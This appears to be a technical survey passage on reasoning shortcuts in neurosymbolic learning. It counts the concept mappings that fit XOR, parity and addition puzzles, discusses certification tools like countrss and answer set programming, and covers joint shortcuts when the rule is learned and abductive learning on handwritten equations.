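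Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so the first equation reduces to *α*(0) = 0 and the second to *α*(1) = 1. By the same reasoning, exchanging 0 and 1 in a longer row preserves the label if the number of bits is even and reverses it if the number is odd.

The training objective has the same symmetry. If the network gives the *i*-th image a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of being a 1, and treats the images as independent, the probability of the label 1 is

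$$P(1 \mid x_1, \ldots, x_k) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - 2p_i)\Big).$$

Replacing every *p<sub>i</sub>* with 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>* reverses the sign of each factor. With an even number of bits the signs cancel, so a network that swaps 0 and 1 has the same loss as one that reads them correctly. The random starting point then determines which of the two it learns.

This may explain why DeepProbLog got 99% of the labels right but only 51% of the bits in Bortolotti and colleagues' four-bit experiment. If the network read each image separately, almost perfect labels would require each run to get nearly all the bits right or nearly all of them wrong. An accuracy near 50% would then have to be an average over runs, about half of which had swapped zeros and ones. A joint extractor could produce the same accuracy in a single run.

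Even with an odd number of bits, XOR provides little training signal at the start. The effect of *p<sub>i</sub>* on the label's probability is the product of the other factors, which are close to zero when the probabilities are near one half. If three images each have a probability of 0.55 of being a 1, changing one of them has only 1% of the effect it would have if the other two probabilities were 0 or 1. The network also can't fit the labels while any image has a probability of one half, since both labels are then equally likely.

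### Complete data and a joint extractor

Marconato and colleagues tested three-bit XOR in the same 2023 experiment as MNIST-Addition. The training data contained all eight combinations, and the models received the true bits instead of images. The researchers again collected 30 nearly optimal models for each of the three training methods.

All 90 models with a joint extractor learned a shortcut, but none of the models that processed each bit separately did. For addition, a smaller share of joint models learned a shortcut under two of the three methods.

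The result for XOR is unsurprising given the number of available mappings. Four of the eight combinations have the label 0 and four have the label 1, and a joint extractor can map each combination to any of the four with the same label. This gives 4<sup>4</sup> × 4<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 mappings, only one of which is intended. A mapping chosen at random would be correct for two of the eight on average.

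More data can't help, because the training data already include every combination. MNIST-EvenOdd has shortcuts because its training data are incomplete, but here they arise because the label discards most of the information in the bits and the extractor can read each combination independently of the others.

### Other formulas

The argument for a shared classifier extends to any formula, as long as the training data are complete and the formula is neither always true nor always false. Reading every image as the same digit fails because it gives every example the same label. The only other possible shortcut is swapping 0 and 1, which fits the data if flipping all the bits never changes whether the formula is true. A shared classifier therefore has at most one shortcut, however complicated the formula is.

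XOR with an even number of bits isn't the only formula that allows this exchange. Another is

$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3),$$

which is true unless all three bits are equal. Bits that are not all equal remain so after they flip, so a classifier can exchange the digits here even though it couldn't do so with three-bit XOR. By contrast, the exchange fails immediately if a row of zeros and a row of ones have different labels. Addition meets the same condition, which Wang and colleagues call M-unambiguity.

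For a joint extractor, only the number of combinations that make the formula true matters. If *T* of the 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations do so and the other *F* do not, the number of mappings that fit is

$$T^{T} \cdot F^{F}.$$

This number is smallest when *T* and *F* are equal, as they are for XOR. A three-bit AND, which is true only for (1,1,1), allows 7<sup>7</sup> = 823,543 mappings, over 12 times as many as XOR. It identifies (1,1,1) with certainty but leaves the other seven combinations interchangeable.

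The table compares the two formulas with complete data for four kinds of extractor. The counts include the intended mapping.

| Extractor | Three-bit AND | Three-bit XOR |
|---|---|---|
| One shared classifier | 1 | 1 |
| A separate network for each position | 1 | 4 |
| Separate networks that may also mix up the positions | 6 | 24 |
| Joint extractor | 823,543 | 65,536 |

Using a separate network for each digit caused no problems for addition, but it does for XOR. Each network can swap 0 and 1, and the label stays the same as long as an even number of networks do so. With three networks, four mappings therefore fit the labels, the intended one and three in which two networks swap their digits. AND doesn't allow any swaps, because the model has to read (1,1,1) as three ones.

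AND has fewer mappings than XOR in the second and third rows of the table but more in the last. Whether one formula is more prone to shortcuts than another therefore depends on the extractor.

### The published three-bit counts

The counts published with countrss for these two formulas use the third kind of extractor in the table, in which each concept depends on exactly one image, but not necessarily the one in its own position. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues describe a similar possibility for addition, in which a model uses the symbols intended for the left digit to represent the right one.

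Three images can go with three concepts in 3! = 6 orders. Each concept can then keep its bit, flip it, or ignore it and always be 0 or always be 1. With four functions for each of three concepts, there are

$$3! \times 4^3 = 384$$

candidates.

With all eight combinations in the training data, no concept can ignore its bit, because under either formula changing any one bit sometimes changes the label. AND also rules out flipping, so each concept must leave its bit unchanged. Since AND treats all positions alike, the concepts can read the bits in any of six orders, which gives 6 candidates. For XOR, either no concept or exactly two can flip, which gives four choices for each order and 24 candidates in total.

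With only one combination, far more candidates fit. Two of the four functions turn any given bit into 0, and the other two turn it into 1. Each possible reading of the three images therefore comes from 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 choices of functions in each of the six orders, or 48 candidates. Four of the eight readings have the right XOR, so 192 candidates fit. For AND, only the reading (1,1,1) gives the label 1, so 48 candidates fit that label. The other seven readings give the label 0, so 336 candidates fit it.

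The rest of the data matter only to a limited extent. The next table starts with one combination and adds three more. The four combinations are (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) for XOR, and (1,1,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) for AND.

| Combinations in the training data | Candidates that fit XOR | Candidates that fit AND |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 384 | 384 |
| 1 | 192 | 48 |
| 2 | 96 | 24 |
| 3 | 48 | 12 |
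| 4 | 24 | 6 |
| 8 | 24 | 6 |

Four well-chosen combinations rule out as many candidates as all eight, but a poor choice of four rules out fewer. For example, if the four XOR combinations are those with the label 0, 48 candidates still fit, including one in which every concept is always 0.

These totals include the intended mapping, so the number of shortcuts is one lower in each case. When the data are incomplete, they also count some mappings more than once. If two concepts don't depend on the images assigned to them, swapping those images leaves the mapping unchanged. The 384 candidates therefore describe only 272 different mappings, and the 192 that fit one XOR example describe 136. With complete data, every concept must depend on its image, so no mapping is counted more than once.

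### How countrss works

Listing candidates soon becomes impractical, so countrss translates the problem into propositional model counting. Model counting means counting the true-or-false assignments to a formula's variables that make the formula true. Fast programs for this already exist, and countrss can use them without modification.

The translation represents the unknown mapping as a set of yes-or-no variables. In the three-bit case, nine variables can record which concept depends on which image, under the condition that concepts and images are paired one to one. Another six can record the value each concept takes when its image is a 0 and when it is a 1. Every assignment that meets the condition describes one of the 384 candidates.

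Each combination in the training data adds a further condition. For (1,0,0) with the label 1, the rule must give 1 when applied to the mapping's reading of (1,0,0). Joining all these conditions with "and" produces one long formula. Each assignment that satisfies it is a mapping that fits the whole training set, so the number of satisfying assignments equals the number of such mappings.

The program's input rule and its output are both in conjunctive normal form, the standard input format for model counters. Users can choose XOR, a random formula or their own rule, and set the share of combinations to include. For three-bit XOR, a share of one quarter means two combinations, and the number of candidates that fit is 96 whichever two the program selects.

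The result depends on the same assumptions as the counting formula and covers only the mappings that the encoding allows. The figure of 24 for three-bit XOR would be far too low for a joint extractor, which has 65,536 mappings.

For small puzzles, countrss can calculate the number exactly. For larger ones, the *rsbench* project site recommends ApproxMC, an approximate counter. ApproxMC adds random parity conditions, each of which removes about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to count. It then doubles that count once for each condition it added.

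The user sets two parameters, *ε* and *δ*, and the estimate is within a factor of 1 + *ε* of the true number with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. For example, if the true number is one million, with *ε* = 0.8 and *δ* = 0.2, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being between about 556,000 and 1.8 million. This is precise enough to compare puzzles whose counts differ by orders of magnitude.

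Counting solutions can also be more work than necessary, because showing that no second solution exists is enough to certify that a puzzle has no shortcuts. He and Li (2025) likewise treat a task as learnable if its constraints have a unique solution.

### Testing for a second solution

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* examines a quick check for shortcuts that one might hope would be enough. The check takes a valid mapping, swaps two of its values and tests whether the result is still valid. If any swap works, the puzzle has at least two solutions and therefore a shortcut.

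The paper's counterexample, which passes this test but still has shortcuts, uses three kinds of image with the intended values 0, 1 and 2. The rule requires the second value to be one more than the first, and the third to be one more than the second, with 0 following 2 as on a clock with three hours. Three mappings satisfy it:

$$(0,1,2), \qquad (1,2,0), \qquad (2,0,1).$$

Swapping 0 and 1 in the first mapping gives (1,0,2), which fails because 0 doesn't follow 1. Every other swap fails too. But moving all three values forward by one step always works, and a test that changes only two values at a time can't detect that shift.

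The paper therefore searches for alternatives directly, using answer set programming. In this style of programming, the user describes what counts as a solution, and a solver finds everything that meets the description. The description first allows every kind of image to have any one value. It then excludes mappings that break the rule. If the first and fourth kinds of image have to add up to 3, for example, the program contains the line

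`:- value(n0,V0), value(n3,V3), V0+V3 != 3.`

which rules out any mapping where they add up to something else.

The procedure next checks that the intended mapping satisfies all the conditions, since a mistake in the rule would make any further result meaningless. Finally, it excludes the intended mapping and runs the solver to look for another solution. Any solution it finds shows the user which digits a model could confuse. If no other solution exists, the puzzle has no shortcuts of the kind described.

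The standard version of the procedure considers only one-to-one mappings, in which no two kinds of image share a value, so it can miss shortcuts. In the paper's own results, MNIST-Half, a puzzle that uses only the digits 0 to 4, has no one-to-one shortcuts but does have one that maps both 2 and 4 to 3. This contradicts the paper's claim that the restriction doesn't matter when checking whether a puzzle has any shortcuts. Trained networks often merge digits in this way, so a puzzle certified under the restriction could still fail in practice. The procedure can also run without the restriction, which is safer.

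### How hard certification can be

Deciding whether a puzzle has any shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to verify once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists. To prove coNP-completeness, *Constraint-Based Analysis* starts with an arbitrary logical formula and builds a puzzle whose shortcuts are the formula's solutions. This reverses countrss, which turns a puzzle's shortcuts into solutions of a formula.

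For each variable, the puzzle has two kinds of image and two values, true and false. A mapping assigns one of these values to each kind. The intended mapping makes all the variables true. The rule accepts any other mapping only if the truth values it encodes satisfy the formula. The formula requires an additional variable to be false, so the intended mapping never satisfies the formula.

The puzzle then has exactly one shortcut for each solution of the original formula. If the formula has no solutions, the puzzle has no shortcuts, so a fast method for certifying puzzles would also recognise unsatisfiable formulas quickly. Because the numbers match, counting shortcuts is also as hard as counting solutions, so it is #P-complete.

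These results concern the worst case, so they don't imply that a particular digit puzzle is hard to check. The arithmetic puzzles in this paper took about a third of a second.

### Results on eight domains

The paper applied its procedure to eight tasks from *rsbench*. Four use MNIST digits, two (CLE4EVR and Kandinsky) involve the shapes and colours of objects, and two (BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA) involve driving scenes. The solver stopped after 10,000 mappings. The last column gives the number of conditions that a repair program had to add to remove every shortcut, including those with shared values.

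| Task | Network outputs to identify | Shortcuts, shared values allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one only | Conditions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Failed |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
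| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed |

The only shortcut for MNIST-XOR swaps 0 and 1. The count of 35 shortcuts for MNIST-EvenOdd matches the number its equations allow, but the *rsbench* site still gives the older figure of 49. Only one of the 35 is one-to-one, the shift by five places.

The large numbers in the lower half of the table are harder to interpret. For these tasks, the solver used between two and eight hand-made examples instead of the real training data. Adding examples can only remove shortcuts, so a result of zero would also have held for the full data. A result of 10,000 or more might not, because the full data might exclude most of those mappings.

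The examples were made by hand partly because the problem is so large. Each combination in the training data needs its own copy of the rule in countrss, and the original Kandinsky task has 18 concepts with three values each, which makes about 387 million combinations. The paper also reduced this task to eight concepts. For the MNIST puzzles, the arithmetic conditions could replace the training data without any such simplification.

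### Repairing a puzzle

Each time the repair program finds a shortcut, it selects an output that the shortcut gets wrong and requires that output to have its intended value. In a small example, four kinds of image have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both constraints. Requiring the second kind to be 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves two mappings. Also requiring the first to be 0 leaves only the intended mapping.

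In a digit puzzle, adding such a condition means annotating a digit. MNIST-EvenOdd needed two, which agrees with the earlier finding that one even and one odd digit are logically sufficient. The repair guarantees only that the intended mapping is the sole solution. Training can still fail to reach it, as it did on this puzzle with supervision of fours and nines.

The program added 21 conditions for 21 outputs on BDD-OIA, and eight conditions for eight outputs on Kandinsky. In both cases it removed the shortcuts by specifying the entire intended mapping, so it did not reduce the amount of annotation needed.

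The two failures are hard to reconcile with the program's design. The program never fixes the same output twice, because any mapping that meets the existing conditions already has the right value there. It should therefore finish within eight steps on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA, but the paper reports that it failed on both within a limit of 100. The paper attributes the SDD-OIA result to weak constraints and notes that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. That explains why a repair might be larger than necessary, but not why shortcuts would remain after every output was fixed. A fault in the encoding or the implementation seems more likely. When the program chose its conditions at random, it failed in 20% of runs on CLE4EVR and in all runs on BDD-OIA, and those failures should also be impossible.

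The paper also derives a minimum for the number of annotations. If each output can have *r* values, one annotation has *r* possible answers, and *q* annotations can distinguish at most *r<sup>q</sup>* mappings. A puzzle with *n* valid mappings, including the intended one, therefore needs at least

$$\lceil \log_r n \rceil$$

annotations. The example with four values and eight mappings needs at least two, and two are enough. The paper states the result for one-to-one mappings, but the same argument applies when digits can share values. MNIST-EvenOdd has ten values and 36 mappings, so it also needs at least two. A puzzle can require more than the minimum if its mappings disagree about many outputs independently. To keep the number low, the paper suggests annotating the output on which the remaining mappings disagree most.

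## Parity of a sum when the rule must be learned too

MNIST-SumParity uses the same pairs of digits as MNIST-Addition, but the label gives only whether their sum is odd. A model that applies this rule can get every label right even if it can't tell a 2 from an 8, because only the parity of each digit matters.

Suppose a shared classifier trains on all 100 ordered pairs. Its mapping *α* fits if *α*(*a*) + *α*(*b*) is odd exactly when *a* + *b* is odd. The classifier must therefore either keep the parity of every digit or reverse the parity of every digit. In both cases, each of the ten digits can take any of five values, so the number of mappings that fit is

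$$2 \times 5^{10} = 19{,}531{,}250.$$

If the label is the sum itself, only one mapping fits the same pairs. Of the 19,531,250 mappings that fit when the label is parity, only 28,800 give every digit its own value, and 50 use just two values, one for all the even digits and one for all the odd digits.

### Models that learn the rule

In the puzzles so far, a programmer wrote the rule, but a concept bottleneck model, like the one in the continual-learning experiment, has to learn it. The original concept bottleneck models of 2020 were trained on annotated concepts. Without annotations, nothing ties each of the concept extractor's ten outputs to a particular digit. The model can use symbol 0 for fours, as long as its rule treats symbol 0 as a four.

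*Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuro-symbolic system that learns its rule as a table. For addition, the table has a row and a column for each of ten symbols. Each cell has a learned confidence for each of the 19 possible sums and contains the sum with the highest confidence. The digit network assigns each image the symbol with the highest confidence, and the answer is in the cell where the two symbols meet. During training, the system sometimes makes these choices at random to explore other options.

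The system's confidence in its answer is the lowest of the three confidences involved:

$$t = \min(t_1, t_2, t_G),$$

where *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> belong to the two symbols and *t<sub>G</sub>* to the cell. Training raises *t* if the answer was right and lowers it if the answer was wrong. Each example therefore corrects only the least certain choice. If the confidences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the correction goes to the symbol for the second image, and the table stays as it is.

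Deep Symbolic Learning got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 97.2% for DeepProbLog, which was given the rule. In a harder version, with a separate network for each position and 20 symbols instead of ten, Deep Symbolic Learning got 97.9%. Daniele and colleagues also kept the trained digit network, replaced the addition table with a new one and trained the system on subtraction, with one example for each pair of digits. It got 98.1% of differences right.

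### Renaming after training

The symbols in such a model have arbitrary numbers, so one has to match them to digits before judging either the digit recognition or the learned rule. In Daniele and colleagues' example, the network uses symbol 0 for fours and symbol 1 for sevens, and the cell in row 0, column 1 of the rule table contains 11. They reorder the columns of the confusion matrix to make its diagonal as large as possible, then reorder the rows and columns of the rule table in the same way. This moves the 11 to row 4, column 7, its place in an ordinary addition table. The model's answers stay the same because the symbols and the table are renumbered together.

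For addition, the learned table can reveal the names by itself. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, show the table that a concept bottleneck model learned from sums. Its top left corner is:

| | Symbol 0 | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Symbol 1 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Symbol 2 | 10 | 9 | 12 |

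A symbol added to itself gives twice its digit, so these three symbols stand for 4, 3 and 6. Anyone who knows the rule is addition can name all ten symbols this way, without any annotated images.

Renaming works here because the sums distinguish the digits. If a shared classifier gave two digits *a* and *b* the same symbol, the pairs (*a*,*a*) and (*a*,*b*) would lead to the same cell, but their labels, 2*a* and *a* + *b*, differ. The model therefore needs a different symbol for each digit, and the 100 pairs then fill in all 100 cells. It can assign the symbols in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and renaming turns each assignment into the intended solution.

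### Joint reasoning shortcuts

When a model learns both parts, "correct" has to mean "correct up to renaming". Let *β*\* be the true rule and *β* the learned one. For a shared classifier, the solution is the intended one if some one-to-one renaming *ψ* of the digits satisfies

$$\alpha(d) = \psi(d) \quad \text{and} \quad \beta(c_1, c_2) = \beta^*\big(\psi^{-1}(c_1),\, \psi^{-1}(c_2)\big).$$

In other words, every digit has its own symbol, and the learned rule gives the same answer for the symbols as the true rule gives for the digits they stand for. Bortolotti and colleagues also allow the two concepts to be swapped in their full definition. A joint reasoning shortcut is any other combination of mapping and rule that fits the training labels perfectly.

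Swapping 0 and 1 in two-bit XOR is a shortcut when the rule is fixed. When the rule is learned too, the definition does not count the swap as a joint shortcut, because the classifier has only given the digits unusual names. This is an exception to the claim by Marconato and colleagues, in the 2026 overview, that every ordinary shortcut is also a joint one.

Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate joint shortcuts with a version of MNIST-SumParity whose training data omit every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. The model maps all even digits to the symbol 0 and all odd digits to the symbol 1, and its rule subtracts the second symbol from the first.

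| Pair | Symbols | Learned rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (even, even) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (odd, odd) | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (odd, even) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (even, odd), not in training | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

The model gets every training label right but every unseen pair wrong, because it answers −1 for unseen pairs, which isn't a possible label. A network that can only answer "even" or "odd" would have to choose one of them for each unseen pair, and the training data doesn't determine which.

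If the parity rule were fixed, the missing pairs would not cause this problem. The remaining pairs still force the classifier to keep all parities or reverse them all, so the same 19,531,250 mappings fit, and every one of them gives the right label for an unseen pair. When the rule must be learned too, even a model that read all ten digits correctly would have 25 cells, those for the (even, odd) pairs, that training never fills. There are 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, ways to fill them.

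Adding the missing pairs rules out subtraction, but the model can still read every digit as one of two symbols, one for even and one for odd. If it uses XOR as its rule, it gets the parity of every pair's sum right. The misreading then causes errors only when the task changes, for example if someone reuses the digit network for addition.

If the training data are complete, a shared classifier can give two digits the same symbol whenever exchanging one for the other never changes the label. For parity, it can merge any even digits with each other and any odd digits with each other. The five even digits can be grouped in 52 ways, and so can the five odd digits, which gives 52 × 52 = 2,704 possible groupings. Only one of these keeps all ten digits apart. If the digits stay apart, the labels determine the whole table, so every joint shortcut in the complete version is a collapse that gives at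 least two digits the same symbol.

Parity causes this problem because it depends only on whether each digit is odd or even. A label for whether the first digit is greater than the second also has only two values, but it would allow no joint shortcuts. If *a* is greater than *b*, the pairs (*a*,*b*) and (*b*,*b*) have different labels, so no two digits could share a symbol. Parity is also safe if the images show only zeros and ones, since changing any single digit changes the label. Daniele and colleagues trained their system on the parity of four such images, and it got 98.7% right on rows of 20.

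### How the number of shortcuts grows

The formula for counting joint shortcuts extends the one for ordinary shortcuts. It runs over combinations of a mapping and a rule, and it subtracts all the intended solutions instead of just one:

$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \ \text{ for all } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G) \Big\} \; - \; C$$

Here *C* is the number of intended solutions, including all the renamings. Bortolotti and colleagues extended countrss to this formula and applied it to MNIST-SumParity with fewer digits. Most of the figures are estimates from an approximate counter.

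| Number of digits | Ordinary shortcuts | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 1.11 × 10<sup>5</sup> | 127 |
| 5 | 370 | 1.16 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 1,400 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.45 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 17,400 |
| 7 | 25,600 | 8.08 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 261,000 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.39 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 4.21 × 10<sup>6</sup> |

These counts also include solutions in which the model exchanges the two positions, which doubles the total. With the digits 0 to 3, for example, 32 mappings fit the fixed rule, so there are 64 solutions, of which one is intended and 63 are shortcuts.

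Most of the growth in the third column comes from cells that the model never uses. If a model has eight symbols available but uses only two, it needs only four of its table's 64 cells, and the other 60 can contain anything. In the last column, tables that differ only in unused cells count as one. By that count, learning the rule multiplies the number of shortcuts for eight digits by about 16.

For all ten digits, with complete data and fixed positions, the grouping argument gives about 8.8 × 10<sup>31</sup> combinations of mapping and table that fit the parity labels. Of these, 3,628,800 are intended.

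### When the labels determine both parts

Bortolotti and colleagues proved that if there are no joint shortcuts, a model that fits the labels perfectly must learn both the digits and the rule, up to renaming. The proof needs the assumptions behind the formula for ordinary shortcuts, plus a condition on the learned rule called extremality. Under this condition, if the network divides its probability between two combinations of symbols that lead to different labels, the rule's answer must be less certain than the more certain of the two answers it would give for each combination alone.

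Without this condition, a network could gain by spreading probability over several symbols in a way that the learned rule can decode. The count would miss this because it covers only mappings that give each digit a single symbol. DeepProbLog and Deep Symbolic Learning satisfy the condition. Concept bottleneck models don't have to, but one that Bortolotti and colleagues trained on addition came close. It met the condition for 95% of the relevant comparisons, and the largest violation was a probability difference of 0.0014.

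### What trained models learned

The experiments compared addition, which has no joint shortcuts, with parity, which has many. In both tasks, the systems trained on complete data and read each image separately. Four of the six systems have already appeared in some form: DeepProbLog with the rule supplied, a concept bottleneck model, Deep Symbolic Learning, and a variant of Deep Symbolic Learning that uses probabilistic instead of fuzzy logic. The fifth, BEARS, is an ensemble method that here trains several digit networks that share one learned rule. The sixth, a self-explaining network, computes new concept weights for every input, so it has no single rule table.

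The table gives F1 scores for labels, digits and the learned rule, in that order, averaged over five runs. Bortolotti and colleagues renamed the symbols before scoring the digits and tested the rule by feeding it the true digits under their new names.

| System | Addition | Parity | Collapse on parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule supplied | 0.98 / 0.99 / – | 0.99 / 0.43 / – | 0.36 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.54 | 0.66 |
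| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.07 / 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Probabilistic variant | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.07 / 0.50 | 0.80 |
| BEARS with a learned rule | 0.76 / 0.87 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.30 / 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 / 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.01 |

The scores of 0.07 and 0.80 are exactly what a model with two symbols would get. It uses two of ten values, so its collapse score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. Renaming can match each symbol to only one digit, for example "even" to 0 and "odd" to 1. The model then recognises every 0, but only about a fifth of the images that it reads as 0 are zeros. The F1 score for that digit is

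$$\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The digit 1 has the same score, the other eight digits score 0, and the average over ten digits is 0.07. Deep Symbolic Learning and its probabilistic variant therefore seem to have learned only the parity of each digit, and renaming can't undo this collapse.

A model that uses only two symbols trains four of the rule's 100 cells, but the test covers all 100. Most of a rule score near 0.5 therefore comes from cells whose contents are arbitrary, and the score doesn't show that the rule is wrong for the two symbols the model uses. The probabilistic variant scores 0.99 on labels, so it must have learned the rule for those two symbols almost perfectly.

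On addition, most systems recovered both the digits and the rule, as the theorem predicts for a perfect fit. But a zero count didn't guarantee success in practice. Without the small entropy term in its training objective, the concept bottleneck model still scored 0.98 on the sums, but only 0.74 on the digits and 0.37 on the rule. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the fit wasn't perfect and the model needn't satisfy extremality.

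### Remedies when the rule is learned

Bortolotti and colleagues also trained the concept bottleneck model on the version without (even, odd) pairs. They tried two kinds of help: annotating the digits, and teaching the rule directly by giving the model the true digits with the correct label. The table gives F1 scores for the labels.

| Digits annotated | Rule taught | Kinds of pair in training | Unseen (even, odd) pairs |
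|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no help, the model got nearly every unseen pair wrong, far worse than guessing. That is consistent with a rule like subtraction, in which an even first digit always counts against the answer "odd". When the rule is fixed, annotating the digits leaves only the intended mapping. It wasn't enough here because it doesn't fill in the 25 missing cells.

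Why teaching the rule alone failed is harder to explain. If the model had learned the correct label for all 100 combinations and had assigned each image a definite symbol, any mapping that fitted the training pairs would also have worked on the unseen ones. Perhaps the digit network spread its probability over several symbols, and the rule handled those mixtures differently because it had been taught only with definite digits.

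On the complete version of the puzzle, annotating more digits improved both the digit and rule scores. Reconstruction and entropy maximisation didn't, alone or together. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to assign the same concepts to altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images, reduced collapse but didn't improve either score.

These failures are surprising because every joint shortcut in the complete version is a collapse. In principle, reconstruction should prevent this by making the model use ten different symbols, and the labels would then determine the rule. The experiment may have been a weak test of reconstruction, which had a weight of only 0.01 in the training objective. Bortolotti and colleagues also kept only the models with the best label scores, which a collapsed model can achieve as easily as a correct one.

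Marconato and colleagues recommend preventing collapse first and renaming the symbols afterwards. But a low collapse score doesn't guarantee that renaming will work. The self-explaining network used nearly all ten symbols on parity, with a collapse score of 0.01, but its digit score after renaming was only 0.49. It must have spread some digits over several symbols and used some symbols for several digits, and a one-to-one renaming can't undo either.

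## Handwritten equations judged true or false

In the handwritten equation task, the input is a row of images forming a binary equation, such as 1 + 1 = 10, and the label indicates only whether the equation is correct. The model also has to learn the rule behind the equations. The training data doesn't specify which image shows a 0, a 1, a plus sign or an equals sign, or what the plus sign means.

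*Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used the task to demonstrate abductive learning, in which a logic program corrects a neural network's readings and the network then trains on the corrections. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) had compared the method to Charles Bowditch's decipherment of Mayan numerals, in which he guessed the values of unknown signs and checked his guesses against calendar arithmetic.

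### Two versions of the task

One version of the task uses equations made of ordinary handwritten digits and operators. The other uses four arbitrary characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets. The equations have the same structure in both versions, but a person couldn't recognise the symbols in the second.

The logic program specifies from the start that a number is a string of zeros and ones and that an equation has the form X + Y = Z. It also specifies that the calculation goes from right to left, column by column, and passes on any carry. It doesn't contain the results of 0 + 0, 0 + 1 or 1 + 1. Each result can have one digit, or two if there is a carry, so the same program can represent addition, XOR or AND.

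The training set had 6,600 equations, 300 for each length from 5 to 26 symbols. Dai and colleagues compared abductive learning with three neural networks that had no logic program: a bidirectional LSTM, a Transformer, and a Differentiable Neural Computer (a network with an external memory). Abductive learning was more accurate on both versions. The accuracy of the other three fell towards chance as the equations got longer. Abductive learning was about as accurate when trained on only the 1,200 equations with at most eight symbols as when trained on the full set. Forty volunteers, who each saw ten labelled equations, also scored lower than abductive learning. They easily told the symbols apart but made mistakes when checking whether a rule was consistent. The networks were small and trained from scratch, so these comparisons are weak evidence about current models.

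### Correcting one equation

Suppose the images show 1 + 0 = 1, the label is "correct", and the program has already learned binary addition. The network misreads the images as 1 + 1 = 1. This contradicts the label, because 1 + 1 is 10 in binary. The program then looks for a small revision that makes the equation correct, and the network trains on the revised symbols as if a person had annotated them.

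Two revisions, 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1, each change only one symbol, so the program can't choose between them by counting changes. That is the measure used in ABLkit's *Handwritten Equation Decipherment (HED)*, a tutorial for an abductive learning toolkit. The program could use the network's confidence to break the tie. If the network gives the first digit a 90% probability of being a 1 and the second a 60% probability, the two revisions have probabilities of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the program picks the correct one, 1 + 0 = 1. If the two confidences were swapped, it would pick 0 + 1 = 1, and the network would train on two wrong labels after originally misreading only one digit.

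An "incorrect" label helps even less, because it fits five of the eight possible readings of an equation with three binary digits, while a "correct" label fits only three. If the images show 0 + 0 = 1 and the network misclassifies them as 1 + 1 = 1, the equation is still incorrect, so the program has nothing to revise.

At the start of training, the program also has to guess the rule. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the untrained network reads all five images as 1. The program replaces the second and fourth symbols with blanks, fills them with + and =, and adopts the rule that 1 + 1 is 1. This teaches the network something about the operators but nothing reliable about the digits, because the program could choose a rule to make any three digits correct.

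The program therefore has to find a rule that fits several equations at once. The 2018 version took samples of five to ten equations and looked for the rule and symbol revisions consistent with as many of them as possible. It could revise at most two symbols at a time. Without a limit, it could always find a consistent answer by replacing every symbol, but that answer would have no connection to the images.

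### Exchanging 0 and 1

Comparing more equations still can't determine which digit is 0. Suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. If the true rule for a column is op, the program can keep every label right by learning

$$\mathrm{op}'(a,b) = \lnot\, \mathrm{op}(\lnot a, \lnot b),$$

where ¬ turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. For XOR, this gives XNOR, which is 1 when the two bits are equal. For AND, it gives OR. Dai and colleagues illustrate their task with a puzzle whose hidden rule is XNOR, but someone who took the other symbol for 0 would solve the same puzzle with XOR.

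Carrying doesn't break this symmetry in the program that Dai and colleagues printed in 2018, even though only 1 + 1 produces a carry. The program looks up the result for each column and passes the first digit of any two-digit result to the next column, and no step treats 0 and 1 differently. After the exchange, 0 + 0 produces the carry, and the carried digit is 0.

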